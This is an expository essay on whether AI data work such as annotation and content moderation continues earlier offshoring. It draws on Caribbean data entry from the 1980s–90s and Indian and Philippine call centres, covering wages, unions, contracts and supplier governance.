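# From Offshored Data Entry and Call Centres to AI Data Work

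## What it means to say that AI data work continues earlier offshoring

AI data work is the human labour of producing, labelling, checking or correcting the data and outputs of AI systems. Edwin Mwaura, who lives in Kenya, has done this work for eight years. He has tagged photographs to train image-recognition software and written prompts for the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies such as Meta and Google buy this kind of work but rarely employ the people who do it. Mwaura has worked mainly for intermediaries, according to *Life After Meta* (2026), an account of Kenyan data workers by WageIndicator, a foundation that collects pay data.

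Those intermediaries belong to the business process outsourcing (BPO) industry, which is older than Mwaura's job. BPO companies run routine office and service tasks for other firms. Call centres are the best-known branch, and *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) also lists human resources, finance, accounting and after-sales support. By the 1980s, workers in the English-speaking Caribbean were already processing airline tickets and credit card records for multinational companies. Labelling photographs in Kenya for an American client seems to continue this kind of work, but that is hard to establish, partly because "continues" can mean two things.

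Much data work is annotation, which means labelling images, text, sound or video so that a model can learn from them. Content moderation, which means deciding whether online posts break a platform's rules, also counts because platforms train automated filters on moderators' decisions. In *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, Tubaro (2025) cites a market-research estimate of 3.77 billion dollars for human-made data services in 2024.

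### Outsourcing and offshoring

Apte and Mason (1995), in *Global Disaggregation of Information-Intensive Services*, distinguish two decisions a company makes about a task. It decides whether to do the task itself or buy it from another company, and whether to have the work done at home or abroad. Buying the task from another company is outsourcing, and moving it to another country is offshoring. An American bank that opens its own typing office in Barbados offshores without outsourcing. If it hires a call-centre company in Nebraska, it outsources without offshoring, and if it hires one in Manila, it does both. The company that buys the work is the client, and the company that sells it is the supplier. Teleservices are services delivered by telephone or data link, such as customer support, remote sales and data entry.

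Others have used these words more loosely. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *International Trade* (2004) that "offshoring" had no commonly accepted definition and was used for several kinds of trade and foreign investment. Counts of offshored jobs from those years may therefore not all measure the same thing.

### Why a service task can leave the country

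A haircut has to happen where the customer is, but Apte and Mason's criteria explain why other services can be done elsewhere. Any service activity combines handling information, dealing with people and physical action. An activity is a good candidate for moving abroad when it consists mostly of handling information, needs little contact with the customer, and doesn't require anyone to be on site. A mixed job can still move abroad if the company can separate the information handling from the rest.

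Dividing office work into tasks that can be done separately takes effort. *Lift and Shift* (Dossani and Kenney, 2003), a study of Indian BPO that draws on interviews at 46 firms, gives the example of a customer complaint. Someone has to understand it, classify it, choose a response, carry out the response and check that it worked, and in principle a different person in a different place could do each step. During the 1990s companies searched their office routines for places to divide the work, which they called reengineering, while digitisation meant the information no longer had to stay on paper. In the United States the work often moved first to small Midwestern towns. This probably saved 20 to 30 percent, but employers soon used up the local supply of workers. Dossani and Kenney treat the move overseas as an extension of the same search. Some jobs were harder to move. If a process is 70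 percent database research and 30 percent talking to clients, it stays where it is until someone can separate the two.

Data entry meets nearly every condition for offshoring, because it involves only information and no contact with customers. The main obstacle in the 1980s was that the records were on paper, so airlines flew their ticket stubs to Ireland or India.

Companies can move call answering offshore, even though the whole job is contact with customers, because the contact runs over a telephone line and much of it can be scripted. Software support agents often work through a decision tree. Agents with a script still have to converse, however, and this can make a simple task harder to move than a difficult one. Dossani and Kenney noticed that difficult technical support for corporate clients sometimes moved to India more easily than simple calls from retail customers, because the retail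 calls demanded a conversational skill that Indian agents were more likely to lack.

Image labelling meets the conditions for offshoring more easily than data entry or call-centre work. The images are already digital, the labeller never meets the product's users, and the client can write the instructions down. A few tasks are exceptions because they require local knowledge. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, a study of platform workers in France, point out that a French voice assistant has to learn French accents and the names of French cities, and that anonymising job applications requires some idea of what a local CV looks like.

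All this makes a link with the older industries harder to prove. If labelling fits the criteria so well, companies would probably have sent it to low-wage countries even if nobody had opened a call centre there.

Meeting the criteria only makes offshoring possible. Cheap labour is the usual motive, but the *World Investment Report 2004* of UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, also lists better quality, economies of scale from gathering scattered work in one place, and access to skills or markets. These motives can overlap. Lower labour costs allowed Indian suppliers to keep spare staff waiting, so they could return a doctor's dictated notes on an intensive-care patient in as little as two hours.

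### Five ways to govern a supplier

A client that outsources work has to get what it wants from people it does not employ. *The governance of global value chains* (2005), by Gary Gereffi, John Humphrey and Timothy Sturgeon, gives the standard account of how clients do this. A value chain is the sequence of companies and workers behind a product or service, with the share of the value each receives. The paper explains the relationship between two firms in the chain by three variables: the complexity of the information that has to pass between them, how far the client can turn that information into written specifications (codifiability), and the capability of the available suppliers.

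| Form | Complexity | Codifiability | Supplier capability | What the relationship looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Low | High | High | The client buys at a price and can easily switch |
| Modular | High | High | High | The supplier meets a detailed specification by its own methods |
| Relational | High | Low | High | Both sides share unwritten knowledge and depend on each other |
| Captive | High | High | Low | The client instructs and monitors closely, and the supplier can hardly leave |
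| Hierarchy | High | Low | Low | The client keeps the work inside its own organisation |

Three variables with two values each give eight possible combinations. Two drop out because simple information that nobody can write down hardly ever occurs. A third drops out because a supplier that cannot meet even a simple written specification gets no order. The client does more of the coordinating and holds more of the power in each successive row of the table.

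The same broad kind of work can fall in different rows. Drawing outlines around vegetables for a small fee is close to a pure market transaction. Marking up medical scans while the client is still working out what it wants would be relational. A new call centre is captive if its agents read from the client's script while the client's staff listen in. In such cases, the client exercises much of its control through the service-level agreement, the part of the contract that sets measurable targets for speed and quality, often with penalties. Economic sociologists use a coarser division between arm's-length ties (one-off, impersonal transactions) and embedded ties, which last and involve trust and shared information.

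Economic geographers object that the five-way scheme covers only one buyer and one supplier at a time, and only a single moment. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of data work that fits no single row of the table. A French worker checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The American client went through a Chinese platform, which used a Japanese website to post the job and a Spanish subcontractor to recruit, while a contractor in Italy handled day-to-day management.

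### Whether suppliers move up

Governments that court this work usually hope it will lead to upgrading, which is a supplier's or a country's move into better-paid and more skilled parts of a value chain. Dossani and Kenney described a plausible route in 2003, in which an Indian office that starts by processing insurance claims might later investigate and value them, and train its accountants to spot fraud. In the table's terms, the supplier's capability would have risen, so a captive supplier should move towards the modular or relational rows, where the client has more reason to keep it satisfied.

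William Milberg and Deborah Winkler, in *Outsourcing Economics* (2013), doubt that clients allow this. As Tubaro and colleagues summarise the argument, a handful of large buyers encourage their many suppliers to compete and build excess capacity, which holds pay down and keeps the suppliers from moving up. Benjamin Selwyn goes further and writes of "global poverty chains". Selwyn argues that firms in rich countries pay workers in poor countries too little, sometimes less than it takes to live on, and that low productivity does not explain their low wages. Tubaro and colleagues suggest that low wages may even cause low productivity, since workers who get no chance to build skills will stay unproductive.

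The main question is whether a supplier that gets better at its work is paid more for it. Optimists expect it to win a better contract, but Milberg and Winkler argue that the buyer has already made sure several rivals are just as good, so the supplier cannot charge extra for its skill. Researchers could settle the question in a given case by checking whether suppliers that took on harder tasks also received a larger share of the final price. Mwaura's experience is discouraging on a smaller scale. After eight years, he finds that employers outside the field see no value in what he has learned. But he is one worker, and workers can be stuck in an industry even when its firms are doing fine.

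### Three jobs that people do for AI

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville divide data work by function, which makes it easier to decide what older trade it resembles. One function, AI preparation, means making training data. For example, a task on a French platform asked workers to tag the tomatoes, carrots and other vegetables in pictures of salads. One worker guessed that the task was for a nutrition app. Another, an unemployed 25-year-old, could not imagine why anyone would pay for this, since everybody knows what a tomato is.

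AI verification means checking the outputs of a system already in use. A transcriber identified in the study as J. spent six months working on the French version of a virtual assistant. She listened to recordings of users, mostly 3 to 15 seconds long, compared them with the assistant's transcripts, corrected the mistakes and tagged any background noise that might explain them.

AI impersonation means doing by hand what a product claims to do automatically. Before they had an algorithm, the founders of Julie Desk, a French start-up that sold an automated scheduling assistant, spent eight months answering every request themselves to learn what to automate. Other cases look more like deception, such as the "smart" anti-shoplifting cameras in French shops that Clément Le Ludec and colleagues traced in 2023 to people watching the footage in Madagascar. The categories also overlap. Once Julie Desk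 had the software, staff still approved each reply before it went out, which is verification.

In their later article, Tubaro and colleagues liken preparation to the export of semi-finished goods and verification to customer support. By that comparison, annotation would most closely resemble the work of the typing office, and J.'s job that of the call centre. Impersonation is harder to place because it depends on the end customer not knowing that a person is involved.

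### The continuity claim and its rival

The same article explicitly describes AI production as another instance of the outsourcing and offshoring that other globalised industries have already gone through. On this account, data workers do badly whether or not they have an employment contract, because they work outside the companies that collect the profits.

The rival claim starts from marketplace platforms, websites that offer tasks to individuals and pay them by the piece, without an employment contract. Amazon Mechanical Turk is the best-known example. *The Platform as Factory* (Altenried, 2020) describes a workforce at home computers, organised by software, that clients can take on and let go in seconds. Altenried argues that such platforms tap "labour pools hitherto almost inaccessible to wage labour". A call centre needs a building, supervisors and people who can turn up for a shift.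 If a platform needs none of these, it most resembles a ride-hailing app, and the obvious remedy is to make platforms treat their workers as employees. According to Tubaro, scholars and policymakers first saw data work roughly this way and only gradually began to describe it in terms of value chains.

Some of the dispute comes from where researchers looked. Early research concentrated on Mechanical Turk, which is platform labour, whereas the work in Antananarivo's annotation offices is outsourced. Muldoon et al. (2024), in *A typology of artificial intelligence data work*, distinguish several types of institution and relate them to different stages of AI data production, so both sides could be right about different segments. The two sides still disagree about whether the technology changes the older offshoring arrangement from within. Tubaro, who favours continuity, concedes that it does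 in content moderation, where people now train the algorithms, check them and step in when they fail.

### Direct descent and resemblance

Tubaro and colleagues conclude that AI supply chains mirror those of consumer electronics and textiles. This can only be a claim about resemblance, meaning that the arrangements are similar but have no traceable link. The article also reports that Madagascar and Egypt, which have served overseas businesses through call centres and similar services since the 1990s, added data services to what they already sold. That is a claim about direct descent, meaning that the same firms, sites, workers or policies moved from the older industry into AI data work, and it needs different evidence from a claim about resemblance.

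Records can show whether AI data work descends from earlier offshoring. A company's accounts might show a call-centre business starting to sell annotation, or a tax-free zone set up for one industry might later house the other. Workers' employment histories and contracts could also show the link. Pidoux and colleagues, several of whom belong to the African Content Moderators Union, report that some people who annotate data and moderate content have contracts describing them as customer service representatives. The report is based on union members' knowledge of these workplaces, and nobody has counted how common the practice is.

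Resemblances between AI data work and earlier offshoring are much easier to find than evidence that practices passed from one to the other. Researchers can compare contracts, systems of targets and monitoring, or the worker's share of the price in each trade. But clients who need codified work from distant people they do not employ will tend to reach the same solutions whether or not anyone showed them how. Resemblance therefore supports only the weaker claim that both trades face the same pressures.

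Shared geography is consistent with both descent and independent origins. A country with low wages and many English speakers would have attracted call centres in 2000 and annotation companies in 2020 even if the two industries were unrelated. Showing descent requires evidence that the later industry used something the earlier one left behind, or that data work did not take hold in similar countries without an outsourcing past. Venezuela, where data work flourished without any earlier outsourcing industry, counts against descent as a general rule, but it is weak evidence about what happened in Kenya or India.

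Neither kind of continuity, descent or resemblance, guarantees the other. A call-centre company could move into AI and replace its salaried staff with freelancers on piece rates, which would be descent with little resemblance. A new company could run its annotation floor exactly like a call centre. If it did so because it had hired its managers from one, that would also be descent, though only the staff records would show it.

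## Offshore data entry in the Caribbean and Asia, 1980s and 1990s

Data entry operators type information from paper documents, such as ticket stubs, credit card slips and insurance forms, into a computer. *Offshore data processing* (Bibby, 1997) reports that companies were already sending this work to the Caribbean in the mid-1960s, when computers ran on punched cards and the paper went by cargo ship. By June 1983, about 40 companies in the United States, Australia and Japan had data entry offices abroad. The Christian Science Monitor's *US firms farming out office work to places like Barbados* described the office of National Demographics, a marketing company in Denver. Three times a week, the company flew boxes of completed questionnaires to Barbados, where 75 people keyed them onto magnetic tape, and the tapes were flown back to Denver.

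### American Airlines in Barbados

American Airlines was setting up a 200-person office on the island that summer. It expected to save $3 million to $4 million a year, or $15,000 to $20,000 per job, even after paying to send the data home. A Barbadian operator earning $2.88 an hour, the top of the range in a 1995 union report, would make about $6,000 a year working full-time. The comparison is rough, because some of the saving came from cheaper office space and the wage is from a later date, but the airline clearly kept most of the gain from moving the work.

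The office became a subsidiary called Caribbean Data Services (CDS), which retyped the details from used airline tickets. A reservation clerk in the United States had already typed the passenger's name, flight and date into a computer, which printed the ticket. But those details did not pass to the accounting department's computer, so once the passenger handed over the ticket at the gate, the department had only the paper.

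*The Caribbean Basin Initiative* (Dawkins, 1988), a study written at the US State Department's training institute after visits to plants on six islands, describes how the airline processed its used tickets. Each evening it gathered the day's tickets in Miami and flew them to Barbados, where operators keyed them. The next day a satellite link carried the data to the airline's accounting centre in Tulsa, Oklahoma. The job took 30 hours from the tickets' arrival. *Have Data, Will Travel*, in Time, reported that an average of 1,100 pounds of documents a day travelled on a plane that also carried holidaymakers.

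CDS employed 309 people in January 1987 and 450 a year later. By the mid-1990s it had about 1,100, nearly half of all the offshore data workers in Barbados. In 1988 it began to look for customers besides its owner, American, with a vice-president and sales staff in Dallas, and it went on to process insurance claims and do accounting for other companies. American had opened the office to save money and now also earned money from it. American had offshored its ticket work to a company it owned, while an insurer that hired CDS was outsourcing its work as well as offshoring it.

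In 1987 the airline repeated the move in the Dominican Republic, where Dawkins found labour costs were about a third of those in Barbados. Airline work soon made up only a tenth of the plant's work. Its 600 operators spent most of their time on jobs for outside clients, such as compiling health insurance claims, according to Willmore's *Export Processing in the Caribbean* (1996), a study for the United Nations' regional economic commission.

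### Satellites and the Jamaica Digiport

Most offshore offices in 1983 still sent their tapes home by air because satellite time cost too much. In 1988 a leased high-speed circuit from the eastern Caribbean to the United States cost $8,000 to $10,000 a month and could carry the output of 1,000 operators working around the clock. Among the plants whose budgets Dawkins collected, one in Barbados spent about 8 percent of its costs on freight and nothing on leased circuits, while another spent about 7 percent on circuits and nothing on freight.

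Cable & Wireless, the British company that ran most Caribbean telecommunications, charged high prices. Several promoters wanted to bypass the company by building "teleports", satellite stations that would connect offices directly to American customers. Dawkins thought data entry could never pay for one. A teleport needed about 200 high-speed circuits to break even, far more than the typists could fill, so it would have to carry telephone calls as well.

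Jamaica built a teleport with Cable & Wireless as a partner. The International Trade Centre's *Leveraging a teleport* dates the founding of Jamaica Digiport International to February 1988, as a joint venture with the American company AT&T and Telecommunications of Jamaica. Tech Monitor reported that AT&T and Cable & Wireless took 35 percent each and planned to use the Intelsat satellite network until a fibre-optic cable was ready. The station opened in 1989 to serve tenants of the Montego Bay Free Zone. It also sold voice services, which were necessary by Dawkins's calculations. Willmore lists toll-free numbers, credit card authorisation for telephone sales, and calls to the United States from 24 cents a minute.

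A company that rented Digiport lines for data entry could therefore have taken up telephone work without moving. By 2007 Jamaica had about 14,000 workers in offshore services, according to a Los Angeles Times (2007) report on the growth of Caribbean call centres. Digiport is a plausible example of data entry developing directly into call centre work, but confirming this would require its tenants' records.

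A free zone is an area where exporters escape most taxes and import duties. Data entry companies wanted these exemptions more than a place inside a zone. Willmore counted 26 data-processing firms in Jamaica in the early 1990s, and 20 were outside the zones, though some of those had nearly the same privileges under a 1956 law. Barbados had no free zone. When Bibby visited in the summer of 1997, it offered a 2.5 percent tax on profits, subsidised offices, half-price international lines and grants covering 75 percent of trainees' wages for up to eight weeks (*Offshore Information Processing in Barbados*, 1997).

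Investors across the region could usually rent a finished building. Willmore thinks this mattered a great deal, because a company that rented its building could respond to a wage demand by leaving or threatening to leave.

### The operators

Much of what is known about the workforce comes from a 1995 survey by Dennis Pantin, an economist at the University of the West Indies, for FIET, an international federation of white-collar unions. *Trade unions and Telework* (Bibby, 1996) reports its main figures. Pantin estimated that about 3,500 people worked in offshore processing in Jamaica, 2,300 in Barbados, 1,000 in the Dominican Republic and about 500 elsewhere in the Caribbean. Women made up 90 percent of the workforce in Jamaica and over 80 percent in Barbados. Most workers were between 17 and 29, and many companies ran three shifts. Firms across the region responded to questions about working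 conditions with what Pantin called "sensitivity if not hostility".

Managers measured the work in keystrokes. An experienced operator averaged about 13,000 an hour, or between three and four a second, and contracts commonly guaranteed 98 or 99 percent accuracy. Some firms in Saint Lucia paid only by the piece or the keystroke. Their workers had social insurance but, Willmore found, no holiday pay.

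Training was short. The CDS plant in the Dominican Republic hired only secondary school graduates who could already type, and gave them a four-week course followed by four weeks of training on the job. In a 1987 University of Sussex study of offshore offices in the Caribbean, Annie Posthuma concluded that the women working there were "acquiring little valuable training or skills". Ruth Pearson, who did fieldwork in Jamaica, reported that operators tended to leave after two or three years because very few could expect promotion. She thought their skills might one day support a better information industry, but conceded that this had not yet happened.

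*Employment and working conditions of low-skilled information-processing workers in less developed countries* (Pearson and Mitter, 1993) draws on evidence from Brazil, Jamaica and Malaysia. It covers public administration as well as offshore firms, and stresses insecure contracts and pay, and weak protection against health hazards. A later International Labour Organization study, *Employment, working conditions and labour relations in offshore data service enterprises* (Dunn and Dunn, 1999), uses case studies to examine Barbados and Jamaica, two of the main Caribbean locations. It takes the organisation's principles for multinational companies as its background.

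Pearson reported, in a chapter published by the United Nations University, that almost nothing had been written about the health of offshore keyboard workers. The best available study, by Angelo Soares in 1991, covered domestic workers at a large public-sector data centre in Brazil. The clerks there could not talk or move about, and a significant number had certified tenosynovitis, a painful inflammation around the tendons. In Jamaica, Pearson saw that many companies had irregular workloads and that operators had considerable freedom in slack periods. Work at an offshore plant that was short of orders might therefore strain the wrists less than work at a busy government office. Pearson expected the risk of strain injury to be higher wherever pay, promotion or job security depended on speed.

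### Why so few joined unions

The law explains only part of the absence of unions. Mitter and Pearson, whom Bibby quotes, noted in *Global information processing* (1992) that working in a free zone often meant losing the right to organise. This was true of factories in Malaysia and South Korea, but not in Jamaica, Mexico or the Philippines. Willmore found no history of union activity in the Dominican zones, although unions were legal there.

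The Barbados Workers' Union told Pantin that most data entry workers did not see themselves as factory workers. Pantin inferred that this perception, rather than company resistance, made them hard to organise. Other evidence suggests that companies did resist. In 1984, workers who tried to organise at one Barbadian establishment faced dismissal after the company threatened to relocate. By 1997 the union had members in most of the large centres but still met resistance over recognition. According to Pearson, companies in Jamaica had explicit strategies to keep unions out because they feared that typists would copy the militant garment workers. Pearson also describes a deliberate effort to present keyboard work as superior to the assembly line. If so, companies were partly responsible for how the workers saw themselves.

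About 200 workers at a data entry firm in Kingston went on strike in 1994 and won recognition for their union in April 1995. On 5 June they arrived at work to find letters saying that the company had closed because of "financial problems". The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove why the company closed.

Dawkins's managers preferred personal favours to collective agreements. Some had an unwritten policy of giving each woman a paid day off every month without asking why. However, a businessman on Saint Kitts had come to prefer dealing with a union, partly because it brought three-year contracts.

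### Keying everything twice

Low wages also changed how suppliers controlled quality. In double keying, two people type the same record separately. Software then compares the two versions, without anyone having to read or understand the text, and someone checks the original wherever the versions differ.

Suppose each typist gets one entry in a hundred wrong, and the mistakes are unrelated. Both will then get the same entry wrong about once in 10,000 entries, and the software will miss the error only if they typed the same wrong thing. About two entries in a hundred will need a second look. The method works less well when the original causes the mistake, because a smudged 7, for example, may look like a 1 to both typists.

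Companies could afford to have everything keyed twice offshore because wages there were lower. In 1995, according to Pantin, data entry workers earned $0.80 to $1.00 an hour in Jamaica and $7.00 to $8.00 in the United States. If operators in both countries typed at the same speed, an hour's work cost $1.60 to $2.00 to key twice in Jamaica and $7.00 to $8.00 to key once in the United States. Keying it a third time would have raised the Jamaican cost to only $2.40 to $3.00. In Barbados, where operators earned $2.00 to $2.88 an hour, keying twice cost $4.00 to $5.76, which left much less to cover freight, equipment and supervision.

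In the best-documented example, Digital Imaging, a Californian company, had two or even three workers in China type the same text, while a smaller and better-paid group in Barbados handled quality assurance. Annotation companies later had several people label the same image for much the same reason.

### The move to Asia

By 1997, Digital Imaging had moved its basic keying from Barbados to a centre near Beijing and to northern Mexico. "Keyboarding in Barbados is not competitive," its senior vice-president, Shane Lynagh, told Bibby that year.

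Barbados was expensive for the region. *The Sustainability on International Business Services in Barbados* (Haynes, Lewis and Peter, 1997), a paper from the island's central bank, reproduces World Bank figures for 1995 that put data entry wages at $2.00 to $2.90 an hour in Barbados, $0.80 to $1.50 in China and $0.60 to $1.50 in India. By 1997 the island's investment agency was quoting $2.50 to $3.25 for a skilled operator. These sources may define the job differently, so they show a wage gap between countries more reliably than how fast wages rose. The World Bank table puts Jamaica at $1.10 to $3.00, mostly above the Chinese range, although Pantin's figure was lower. Bibby also found companies turning to China for the cheapest keying, so wages can explain why Digital Imaging sent its work there.

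In 1983 companies already had offshore offices in India, Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines, and a Dallas firm had set up a 200-worker plant in China. Philippine data entry exports then grew from about $3 million in 1987 to $14 million in 1990, according to industry estimates in the Los Angeles Times' *Cheap--and Smart--Labor* (1991). One Manila company, Saztec, employed about 1,600 people, more than CDS had in Barbados. Filipino operators typed the catalogue of France's new national library.

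A 1992 study funded by the World Bank ranked the Philippines first in the world for remote data entry, with operators at 2,000 keyboards entering over 100 billion keystrokes a year. It put the price of 10,000 keystrokes at $4 to $6 in the Philippines and $65 in the United States. The American price looks wrong, because a worker paid $8 an hour and entering 13,000 keystrokes an hour would earn only about $6 for 10,000 keystrokes.

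Mexico also competed on wages, but estimates of its workers' productivity differed. In The Christian Science Monitor's *More-skilled Mexico now pulls US data-entry work* (1999), some analysts said it took three Mexican workers to do the work of one American, while a manager at Datamark, a company with experience in Mexico, put the ratio at less than two to one. Mexican workers were cheaper even at three to one. Three of them, at $4 to $10 a day each, cost $12 to $30, while one American at Pantin's rates cost $56 to $64 for eight hours.

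### Machines that read the tickets

CDS's ticket work depended on a gap that airlines could close with scanners that read the printed stub, or with direct capture, in which a machine records the data as the transaction happens, so nobody has to retype it. United Airlines was already processing about 60 percent of its ticket stubs by machine in 1988. Going further would have meant installing expensive equipment everywhere United flew, and industry leaders told Dawkins that most companies would still find manual data entry cheaper.

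Employment in the Barbadian data industry fell in 1996 after several years of rapid growth. Haynes and colleagues blame new technology for slowing the expansion of CDS and closing Donnelley, an American-owned operation. Donnelley may not have left Barbados entirely. Luxner's *Offshore Number Crunching* describes a Barbadian division of R.R. Donnelley Financial that started in 1986 by preparing film for book printing and came to employ 185 people converting companies' financial reports for filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

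Keying declined gradually. In 1997 Digital Imaging was still processing delivery records for FedEx and UPS, and Lynagh saw almost unlimited demand for digitising old paper archives. But the stock of archives was finite, and new transactions, such as the airline tickets issued every day, were the easiest work to automate.

Barbados also lost some work for political reasons. Canadian insurers processed claims there, and Ontario's government tried to stop jobs from leaving the province.

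### Whether the host countries moved up

Barbadian officials knew that simple keying would move elsewhere and hoped to replace it with better-paid work, some of which did arrive. Digital Imaging's Barbadian staff prepared scientific texts for Oxford University Press, Elsevier and Macmillan, which could involve typesetting complex formulae. Other workers authorised insurance claims, which takes judgement as well as typing. Yet Pantin found in 1995 that data entry still made up 88 percent of offshore work in Barbados and 76 percent in Jamaica.

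Dawkins considered selling to American companies the biggest barrier to growth for island firms, and found that local businesses had little experience of it. CDS ran its sales from Dallas. When its workers moved from ticket stubs to insurance claims, the sales staff and the profits remained with an American parent. Barbados received mainly wages, which accounted for 74 percent of spending in a 1994 study of two data companies on the island.

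Some firms were Barbadian-owned. One of them, CAST Information Processing, keyed job-seekers' CVs for American employment agencies and sent some of the work to subcontractors at home. But the government placed its greatest hopes in Total Technology Solutions, a joint American and Indian venture that set out to write software in Bridgetown. Most of its programmers came from India, because too few Barbadians had the technical skills.

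Indian firms had gone further from the same start in data entry. A 1996 World Bank study by Robert Schware and Susan Hume, reprinted in part by Haynes and colleagues, identified at least three that used data entry as a way into software. Datamatics, founded in Bombay in 1975 to do outsourced data entry, later set up offshore software development centres for clients such as AT&T and Singapore Airlines. At Decision Support International in New Delhi, some staff produced CD-ROMs and databases while others still keyed data from paper and microfilm. These cases show that a data entry company could move into software, but three firms are a small sample of an industry of about 600. Many Indian companies had instead entered software by sending programmers to work at clients' offices abroad.

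## Call centres and remote sales in India and the Philippines, mid-1990s to 2010

Live telephone work generally moved overseas later than data entry because a call centre has to answer while the customer waits, whereas a data entry office could receive a box of ticket stubs in the evening and send back the data the next day. American Express opened a back office in India in 1993 and British Airways followed in 1996, but both began with paperwork. General Electric, which arrived in 1998, opened the Indian telephone operation that outside suppliers later copied, according to Phil Taylor and Peter Bain in Burgess and Connell's *Developments in the Call Centre Industry* (2006). Taylor and Bain estimate that between 75,000 and 115,000 people worked in Indian call centres by June 2003.

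### What made telephone work movable

An automatic call distributor puts incoming calls in a queue and passes each one to the next free agent. A bank no longer needed staff in every branch to answer the telephone, because one building could take calls from the whole country. Linked software brought up the customer's record on the agent's screen as the call arrived, so the agent didn't have to be near the files. Companies in Britain and other rich countries put these call centres in regions with low wages and rents.

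Sending calls farther away required cheap, reliable lines. India had a public telecommunications monopoly until 1999, when the government began to let in many private companies. Dossani and Kenney found that within a few years quality and prices were approaching those of rich countries, though mainly in the larger cities.

India also had a large supply of educated workers. Perhaps two million graduates entered its labour market each year, and many had few other job options. Snigdha Srivastava and Nik Theodore, in another chapter of Burgess and Connell, cite yearly pay of $2,400 to $4,000 for an Indian agent and $16,000 to $20,000 for an American one. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reported that American agents could earn in the high $30,000s, so the pay gap depends on which jobs one compares. Indian cities could staff much larger centres. The median operation in Dossani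 and Kenney's sample had 1,000 employees, while the average American call centre had fewer than 400.

### Subsidiaries and suppliers

A client could open its own subsidiary in India or hire an outside supplier. The industry calls such a subsidiary a "captive", and Gereffi and colleagues would class it as a hierarchy.

A subsidiary kept the profit and know-how inside the company and had a guaranteed customer. Subsidiaries brought in more revenue at first, slightly more than twice as much as outside suppliers, according to a 2003 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey. Outside suppliers could start faster and serve several clients from one building. They included American outsourcing companies such as Convergys and Sykes, offshoots of Indian software firms, and start-ups that had answered emails for internet companies until the dot-com crash.

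Outside suppliers also took on risks that their clients would otherwise have carried. EXL Service, the largest Indian independent in 2002, earned 90 percent of its revenue from one American insurer, Conseco. When Conseco filed for bankruptcy that December, the staff on its account fell from more than 800 to 175 in about four months. Even a supplier with steady clients had desks standing idle for much of the day, because American office hours fall during the Indian night.

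### Mumbai and Kansas City

Srivastava and Theodore reproduce an estimate, based on Dossani and Kenney's research, of what an hour of call-centre work cost in 2002.

| Dollars per hour | Kansas City | Mumbai |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 10.00 | 1.50 |
| Equipment | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Other costs | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Supplier's profit | 2.08 | 2.06 |
| Price to the client | 12.47 | 4.12 |

Labour cost $8.50 an hour less in Mumbai than in Kansas City, and the client paid $8.35 an hour less, so almost all of the wage saving went to the client. The Mumbai supplier made about the same profit per hour as its American counterpart. Labour accounted for 36 percent of the price in Mumbai and 80 percent in Kansas City.

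This split rests on assumed mark-ups of 20 percent in the United States and 100 percent in India. Dossani and Kenney also published a version with the same labour costs but prices of $15.30 and $3.66. In that version, the client saves more than the entire wage gap because the Kansas City supplier adds a larger profit. Both versions favour the client, although neither records what a particular company was paid. Savings on a whole operation were probably smaller, perhaps because clients still had to pay to move and supervise the work. NASSCOM, the Indian software and services association, promised 40 to 60 percent.

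### From the contract to the call floor

An American company that hired a Mumbai supplier controlled the agents mainly through the service-level agreement. Noronha and D'Cruz (2020), in *The Indian IT Industry*, note that such agreements set targets and penalties, the unit the client pays for, and the reports the supplier must send. The client demands better results at each renewal.

A contract might require the supplier to answer 80 percent of calls within 20 seconds. To meet that target, the operations manager works out how many agents must be logged in during each half-hour, and the team leader has to keep that many at their desks. Even a toilet break can put the target at risk. At one of three Indian centres where the researcher Datta did fieldwork in the early 2000s, agents had to raise a blue flag to ask for a break during busy periods.

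*Experiencing depersonalised bullying* (D'Cruz and Noronha, 2009) gives the fullest account of this chain from the agents' side, based on interviews with 59 agents in Mumbai and Bangalore. Shifts lasted eight or nine hours, with two breaks of 15 minutes and one of 30. Large displays showed agents how many callers were waiting. When call volumes rose, managers shortened the breaks or extended the shift, often without overtime pay. An agent who kept missing targets went for "retraining", which everyone understood as notice of dismissal.

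### Six minutes or five

Average handling time measures how long an agent spends on a call. Some centres count the typing afterwards separately, but the following example includes it.

Suppose 100 agents each work a 480-minute shift and are busy with calls for 85 percent of it. They need some slack because calls arrive unevenly and customers would otherwise wait too long. Each agent is busy for 408 minutes, enough for 68 six-minute calls, so together they handle 6,800. If the average call falls to five minutes, 84 agents can handle the same total by taking about 81 calls each.

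Who gains when a call is a minute shorter depends on whether the client pays by the minute or by the call. Suppose an agent costs the supplier $20 a shift, and the client pays either 10 cents a minute or 60 cents a call. For a six-minute call, the two prices are equal.

| | Client pays | Agents cost | Left for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes, either price | $4,080 | $2,000 | $2,080 |
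| Five minutes, price per minute | $3,400 | $1,680 | $1,720 |
| Five minutes, price per call | $4,080 | $1,680 | $2,400 |

Under per-minute pricing, the client saves $680 and the supplier earns $360 less than before. The supplier therefore has a reason to prolong calls, so the client needs a limit on handling time in the contract. Under per-call pricing, the supplier gains $320 and the client saves nothing. The supplier then has a reason to rush calls, and it is paid twice if a rushed customer calls back, so the client needs some check on whether the agent solved the problem.

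The supplier may not keep its gain for long, since the client can ask for a lower price at renewal or switch to another supplier. In *Expanding Global Production Networks* (Kleibert, 2015), a director at a foreign-owned supplier in the Philippines says that clients would end a contract if a rival offered "ten cents lower per call". Under either pricing method, the agents would gain from working faster only if the supplier chose to share the savings as a bonus, and 16 of them might lose their places on the account.

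### Scripts, recordings and scores

A script tells the agent what to say and in what order. Kiran Mirchandani, a sociologist cited by Taylor and Bain, found that for the most basic work, foreign companies sent India the same scripts and procedures they used at home. At one Mumbai centre, calls lasted between 30 seconds and three minutes. A speaker at a 2003 industry conference thought a couple of weeks' training was enough for credit card applications or basic customer service. Scripts were useful to the client because they fixed what the customer heard and made it easier to move the work to another supplier.

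Clients could use recordings to check whether agents followed the script. The centres that D'Cruz and Noronha studied stored every call, and analysts reviewed a random selection. They graded how agents opened and closed the call, followed the script, spoke English and handled angry customers. Supervisors, and sometimes the client, also listened to live calls remotely, which agents knew as "call barging". In "side-jacking", a supervisor sat beside the agent and listened.

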